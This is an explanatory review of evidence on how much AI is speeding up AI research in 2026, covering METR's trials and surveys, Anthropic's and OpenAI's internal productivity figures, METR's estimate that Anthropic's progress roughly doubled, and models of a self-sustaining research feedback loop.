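METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the programmers who gained most from AI had become the least willing to take part.

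Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who joined the study, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but none of the others. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the programmer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the total for the remaining seven falls from 14 hours to 13, a saving of only 7%.

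Agents also made working time harder to record. Programmers often worked on something else while an agent was busy, so the hours they reported for a task could not be compared with the hours they would have spent doing it by hand. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up programmers materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure how much. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign AI access by person instead of by task.

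### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper, and people can answer them without giving up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and separately how AI changed the value of their work. The median estimate was a 3x speedup. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median estimates ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

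AI can increase speed more than it increases the value of the work, because it changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher works 160 hours a month, all on one main project. With AI, the same work takes 120 hours, and the researcher spends the other 40 building dashboards and tools that would have taken 320 hours by hand. Doing everything without AI would have taken 480 hours, so the researcher works 3 times as fast with AI. But if the dashboards and tools are worth 40% as much as the work on the main project, the month's output is worth only 1.4 times as much as it would have been without AI.

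Even the lower numbers are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Respondents also recalled that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. METR's staff, who know about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

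METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. It still considers the survey's averages plausible.

### Anthropic's code and staff estimates

Anthropic has published three figures that people often quote together, although they measure different things. The first is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code Anthropic merged (added to its shared code as finished changes) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's lines and other programs generate some of the remainder automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's share is similar, according to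 The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster it makes engineers. An engineer who no longer types code may spend just as long explaining the task to the AI and reading and correcting its output. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

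Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code is for jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

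The third figure comes from a poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still include such work. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below four, partly because METR found that programmers overestimate their gains.

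Taken literally, a fourfold productivity uplift is a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it to mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without tiring. If this were true, the post's author would expect powerful AI much sooner.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used that survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR reports elsewhere that the company's published survey on Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so each answer changes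 the result by more than five percentage points.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The poll of 130 people largely solves the problem of sample size, but it still relies on staff to imagine their work without AI. METR recommends that companies also ask managers, who may judge the gains less personally.

### OpenAI's research intern

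In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, said the company had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

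This definition is about what the agents can do, so a company could meet it without doing research any faster. Over the previous six months, people also still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Much of OpenAI's other evidence is about how heavily its staff use AI. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, while agent use, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), grew about 22-fold. A share that grows 100-fold must start at 1% or less, so the increase is large partly because OpenAI had been using so little compute this way. OpenAI acknowledges that neither number measures research progress.

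By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The figure was almost nothing in February and about $150 in June, according to a chart described by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Willison guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. In total, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

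Spending and running time measure the inputs to research. Agents use as many tokens testing a bad idea as a good one. The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output, and it reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, which may explain some of the increase. A less ambiguous sign, reported by the company, is that researchers now ask for technical help less often in one of its main support channels. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few came. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

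OpenAI has also described one model helping to produce another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a short, rather vague prompt, and it found the settings, chose the chips and started Luna's post-training, which is the training that follows a model's initial run. An OpenAI employee later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training, so Sol had mainly adapted them to a smaller model. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two senior researchers an extra two weeks.

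So Sol saved roughly one person-month of skilled work, which is useful but far less than designing a successor would take. Sol also rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models, and OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that this and related work reduced serving costs by 20%. The 20% reduction was measured, but it may be hard to repeat.

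### What eight times as much code implies

Four measures of AI's effect are easy to confuse: lines of code, task speed, the value of a person's output, and a laboratory's pace of research. Lines of code increase if AI writes longer programs that do the same thing, and task speed increases if AI quickly finishes jobs that hardly matter. The value of a person's output accounts for the importance of the work, but the pace of research also depends on the laboratory's computing power and on the work AI has not sped up.

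Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to infer the value of researchers' output from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result. The simplest version of the argument uses a standard economic formula:

research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here C is the amount of code a researcher produces, N is the amount of other work they do, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time they spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and C rises eightfold while N stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

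This formula assumes a fixed value for how easily extra code can replace other work. Kwa's more general formula lets this vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ. σ is 0 if code is useless without a matching amount of other work, and higher if code can replace other work more easily. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Speed-up in coding that would explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
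|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, extra code adds little value, so researchers spend less time coding. For them to produce eight times the code in a third of the time, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, and they have much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

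The effects cancel almost exactly when the amount of code rises by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which happens to be close to Anthropic's 8. The method will become less reliable if the amount of code keeps growing. With 20 times as much code, the same three values of σ would give uplifts of 3.4, 4.5 and 6.0.

The estimate is far more sensitive to β. Kwa set it at 50% because that was roughly the median answer among the people he asked. The simple formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers used to spend their time.

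Counting lines of code may also overstate the speedup. Kwa compared the code of ten programmers from METR's 2025 trial and estimated that they wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, though the true figure could be between 1.2 and 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much. Kwa also considers a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Together, the two adjustments reduce the uplift to about 2.

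Kwa also assumes that researchers use their time well, which is questionable. People at METR generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws how a project's tasks depend on each other, and some researchers may enjoy working with agents. Programmers in the 2025 trial could choose not to use the AI, but they usually used it even though it slowed them down.

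On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at the rest of their work, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. After weighing all this, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift, which is above the range in METR's survey and well below the estimate by Anthropic's staff.

### From one researcher to a laboratory

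Even if every researcher got 2.5 times as much done, the laboratory would speed up less, because it would still have the same number of chips for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table applies the formula to the estimates of uplift, with compute held constant.

| Source of the estimate | Individual uplift | Pace of research |
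|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 | 1.2 times |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 | 1.5 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.1 times |

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's statement therefore fits a large gain for individual researchers, but not an uplift of 4 unless compute matters more than the formula assumes. The exponents are guesses, and if labour's were 0.4, an uplift of 4 would speed up research 1.7 times.

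AI assistance can keep accelerating research only if the uplift keeps rising as the models improve. Participants in METR's survey expected their uplift to rise from 2 in March 2026 to 2.5 a year later, which by the same formula would speed up research by another 13%. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which alone would make research 1.6 times as fast.

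## The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR measured Anthropic's progress, whereas estimates of uplift only predict how much faster a laboratory should progress. Outsiders can check part of the evidence for the speed-up, but very little of the evidence for its cause.

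### Eleven weeks at the company

A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

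Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including forecasts for a future model and separate figures for reinforcement learning and pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

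The scores of unreleased models were especially useful because product launches show progress late or not at all. Anthropic's staff can use a model before customers do, and some models never go on sale. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees got access to it.

### Anthropic's version of the capabilities index

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

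To look for an acceleration, Anthropic splits the record at a chosen model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. In April 2026, Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, splitting the record at Claude Opus 4.5. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, an acceleration of 1.86 times, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

METR analyzed newer models and got nearly the same result. It estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

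Doubling the slope means squaring the annual growth factor of effective compute, because each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points to the index. If effective compute used to grow 13-fold a year, it would now have to grow 169-fold.

METR based its overall conclusion on the index and other evidence, some of which it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that they were not unanimous. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

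### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choices in the analysis, such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

Nobody knows whether the index has equal units. If a point is easier to gain at 160 than at 140, the curve will steepen even if research has not sped up. The data are also thinnest at the top of the scale, because the newest models already solve most of Anthropic's benchmarks. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic based its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 on only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

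The acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports two more reasons why 1.9 could be too high. Anthropic's newest models may be overfitted to the benchmarks and so score higher than their general ability warrants. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before October 2025, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison. If its normal pace was 20 points a year, for example, the current pace of 29 points would be only 1.45 times as fast.

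All of these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's models are very probably improving faster on this kind of task. Whether the pace has doubled is less certain, and the index contains little evidence about work that is hard to score.

### OpenAI's acceleration in 2024

Anthropic was not the first laboratory to speed up. According to Epoch AI, the best score from any company on the public index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

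The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, uses this history to challenge METR's explanation. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. AI agents could not have caused OpenAI's acceleration, because they programmed too poorly in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic later.

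If AI assistance had produced a second acceleration, nostalgebraist argues, the industry's best score should now be rising about four times as fast as it did before the first. Epoch AI's data up to June 2026 show no such increase. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 153.1, and Claude Fable 5, released the following June, a score of 162.5. That is a rise of about 17 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. Given the uncertainty in the two scores, the rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 24 points a year, which excludes a doubling to 30. On these figures, Anthropic was catching up with the leaders at least as much as it was moving the whole field forward.

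METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't answer nostalgebraist's objection, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total compute grows at the old rate. METR did see how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, which is the information needed to test the objection. But the public report gives no figures for how much each stage of training contributed to the acceleration.

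The two explanations are partly compatible. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and its claim about AI concerns the pace in October 2026. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have kept it going. Moving compute to reinforcement learning gives mostly a one-time boost, which is some reason to expect this. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond 2024, when agents were much weaker than now. So a year of fast progress is not enough to show that AI caused it.

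Later data should help distinguish between the explanations. Anthropic's slope should have changed once and then stayed constant or declined if reasoning training was the cause, but it should keep rising if AI's help is growing. If Anthropic stays in the lead at its new pace, the industry's best score would also have to start rising faster, and a late start on reasoning training would no longer be enough to explain the acceleration.

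### A single jump with Mythos

The acceleration could also be a single jump. Until April 2026, Anthropic's largest models were the Opus series. Claude Mythos Preview came from a new and larger series, and it scored far above the earlier trend. A larger model can raise the score once, and make a line drawn through the scores steeper, without any change in how fast the company makes discoveries.

Mowshowitz thinks this reading fits the public models but not the full data. METR's unreleased models continue the steeper trend after Mythos Preview, and adding recent models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. This is METR's main reason for thinking the change is lasting.

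A jump combined with a smaller change of pace is harder to rule out. In a November comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model and to train the next one, so dprkay also tried starting the faster pace ten weeks later, which gave a ratio of 1.69.

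The table shows why the data can't easily separate these readings. It gives the points gained since the break, starting from the old pace of 15.5 points a year. The jump sizes are invented.

| Time since the break | 7-point jump, then the old pace | 4-point jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | No jump, 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.8 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| 1 year | 22.5 | 29.3 | 29.5 |
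| 2 years | 38.0 | 54.5 | 58.9 |

After six months, a jump alone looks the same as a lasting change. After a year it is seven points behind, which is enough to notice. The mixed case is still almost identical to the lasting change after one year and differs from it by only about four points after two. Epoch AI's scores for single models are uncertain by about three points in either direction.

If part of the rise came from a larger model, AI assistance has to account for an acceleration of perhaps 1.6 times instead of 1.9. dprkay guesses that METR is right about the current pace, but that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. A pace that rose during the year would be consistent with AI's help growing, though dprkay also warns that the pattern could be noise.

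### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The public evidence for this figure is thin, and EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role. Brinsa relays one Anthropic researcher's account that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI, the researcher says, they now try far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but the account doesn't show how many of the additional ideas led to better models.

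According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a factor, and one of them considered it the biggest. Another researcher favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Steady growth in staff was already part of the old trend, so hiring could explain an acceleration only if it sped up or if the new staff were unusually good. METR had data on staff numbers, so it was better placed than outsiders to judge this.

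METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mainly from people working faster with AI. This counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but not in Anthropic's strict sense, which requires full autonomy.

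METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld it on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

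Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

METR does not appear to have set out to find a large effect. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula relates labour and compute to the pace of research, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The 80% figure is best treated as the informed opinion of people who saw the data. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but nobody can yet reproduce it.

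### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The result matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting the threshold in the July 2026 version. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

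In April 2026, Anthropic described AI's contribution as well short of a sustained doubling. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR also read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

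METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is below 2, so Anthropic's public statement was accurate for this indicator. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, because the measurement could easily be off by a few tenths in either direction.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research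 substantially before fully automating it.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on the comparison period. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared the new pace with an average that may have been unusually slow. The policy also covers capabilities in general, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. But the policy requires only a plausible link between the acceleration and AI, and METR's 80% comfortably meets that standard.

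### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra infers the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from the pace of progress in its models. She argues that if AI has doubled that pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive.

Cotra starts by treating progress in capabilities as growth in effective compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all of the additional growth. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth, they must now provide three times as much to double the total. If they used to provide two-thirds, they must provide 2.5 times as much. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

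Finding better algorithms takes labour and experimental compute. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute has not grown faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the exponent for labour.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour exponent 0.4 | Labour exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | Labour exponent 0.55 (Greenblatt) |
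|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 times | 9.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 times | 15.6 | 9 | 7.4 |

Cotra's last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. After several months of faster progress, Anthropic has used up more of the easy discoveries than it would have at the old pace, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. If the faster progress has produced one extra doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling makes research 30% harder, labour must rise by a further factor of 1.3 squared, or 1.69, which turns 6.3 into about 10.6. The 30% is invented, but it illustrates how Cotra could arrive at her estimate of about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

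Cotra compares a tenfold increase to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more valuable than ten times as many staff, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

She assumes that Anthropic's experimental compute stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a laboratory can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. If experimental compute were twice what the old trend would have provided, the required increase in labour would fall from 6.3-fold to about 3.1-fold. A smaller overall acceleration would also reduce the required increase. If the acceleration were 1.4 times and algorithms used to supply half of the growth, discovery would have to be 1.8 times as fast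 and labour 3.2 times as productive, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to one from October, when Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement adds little support to either. The staff figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed.

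Kwa's estimate of uplift, which used figures from the second quarter of 2026, suggests a smaller effect. An uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. If algorithms provide half of all progress, capabilities would improve about 1.3 times as fast as before. Researchers may have gained much more from the models they were using by October. If they did not, either AI's share of the acceleration is below 80%, or the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

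## Estimates of the whole feedback loop

Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing while its progress sped up. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without that growth. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether it would by putting measured values into the condition derived from Jones's equation. They concluded that the feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, but was getting stronger.

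### A threshold of 15% per index point

They write the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI agents. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

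They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how efficiency affects capability. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means that each index point has to add more than about 17% to research effort (15% as a continuous rate). Suppose that better algorithms raise the score by one point, which takes about 17% more efficiency. The next ideas are then harder to find, and with a return of 1 the laboratory needs 17% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. If the better model supplies exactly that much, growth continues at a steady pace without new staff or chips, and if it supplies more, growth accelerates.

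Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that effect, so Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no productivity gain at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview. That works out to about 9% per point, well below 15%.

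### Why a twelvefold uplift is not enough

At the threshold rate, research effort would have had to grow about 12-fold over the same 16 points. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were reporting a labour uplift of about 12 by October 2026. The two numbers measure different things, so the match is a coincidence.

The 12-fold requirement is for research effort as a whole, and labour is only part of that. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, 12 times the labour with the same chips raises research effort by the square root of 12, or about 3.5-fold. Raising it 12-fold through labour alone would take nearly 140 times the labour. Under the same assumption, the fourfold uplift behind the 9% estimate only doubles research effort, which lowers the estimate to about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in research is usually smaller than the gain in human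 productivity.

The newer models also score higher than Opus 4.8, so the required research effort is higher too. If they scored six points higher, for example, research effort would have to be about 30 times its level at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

However, the average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Early models probably helped researchers very little, so most of the uplift may have come from the last few points. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, staff surveys at Anthropic showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At the index's usual pace of 15 points a year, that is an increase of about 13% per point. The true figure was probably lower, since Mythos Preview was above the usual trend. This estimate also describes labour rather than research effort.

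In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also infer that each additional point has recently been adding more uplift than the one before. They extend this trend in a straight line to the date when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The result is July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier.

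### What the acceleration at Anthropic implies

METR's findings provide a check that depends less directly on staff's estimates of their own productivity. If METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration, AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026. Solving Jones's equation with this figure gives the research effort that AI must have added.

The table uses the calibration's inputs. Algorithmic efficiency initially triples each year, outside research inputs also triple each year, and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year. The return to research is 1 throughout. The results depend on how quickly AI's help arrived and on λ, the exponent for duplicated work. For the middle row, the table uses an estimate Lifland and colleagues consider, that AI may have been speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026.

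| How AI's effect on the pace of progress grew | Research effort added per point, λ = 1 | Research effort added per point, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From nothing to 1.7 times in twelve months | 8% | 13% |
| From 1.2 to 1.7 times in six months | 10% | 14% |
| From nothing to 1.7 times in six months | 13% | 21% |

Most of these figures are just below the 15% threshold. A company's progress can therefore speed up a great deal while the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain the acceleration alone, because its growing staff and chips make up the difference. But if AI's help arrived suddenly and researchers duplicate much of each other's work, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If AI had made progress only 1.3 times as fast, the figures in the last row would fall to 8% and 13%.

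Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is too early to tell from these numbers whether the acceleration would compound without growth in inputs.

### The weakest inputs

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year for pretraining but also list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

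| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Research effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 790-fold |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold (the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

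If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise in research effort is more than enough, but a fourfold rise in labour alone still falls short because it only doubles research effort. Replacing a single input with another published estimate would therefore change the calibration's result.

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much the company spends on agents compared with staff and experiments. Counting it would lower the return and raise the threshold.

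The least certain input is the effect of capability on research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They suggest estimating it from budgets. A company that spends efficiently will spend more on whatever adds more to its research, so the share of its research budget spent on running agents indicates how much a 1% increase in AI labour would add. Older estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson imply that a model one index point better is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of the old one.

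At 30%, agents would need about half of the research budget for the loop to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. This is a reason to expect the feedback to strengthen as companies spend more on agents, but the estimate uses data from 2023 that cover different kinds of AI work. In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of its agent use with its labour costs, which is close to the data needed for the calculation.

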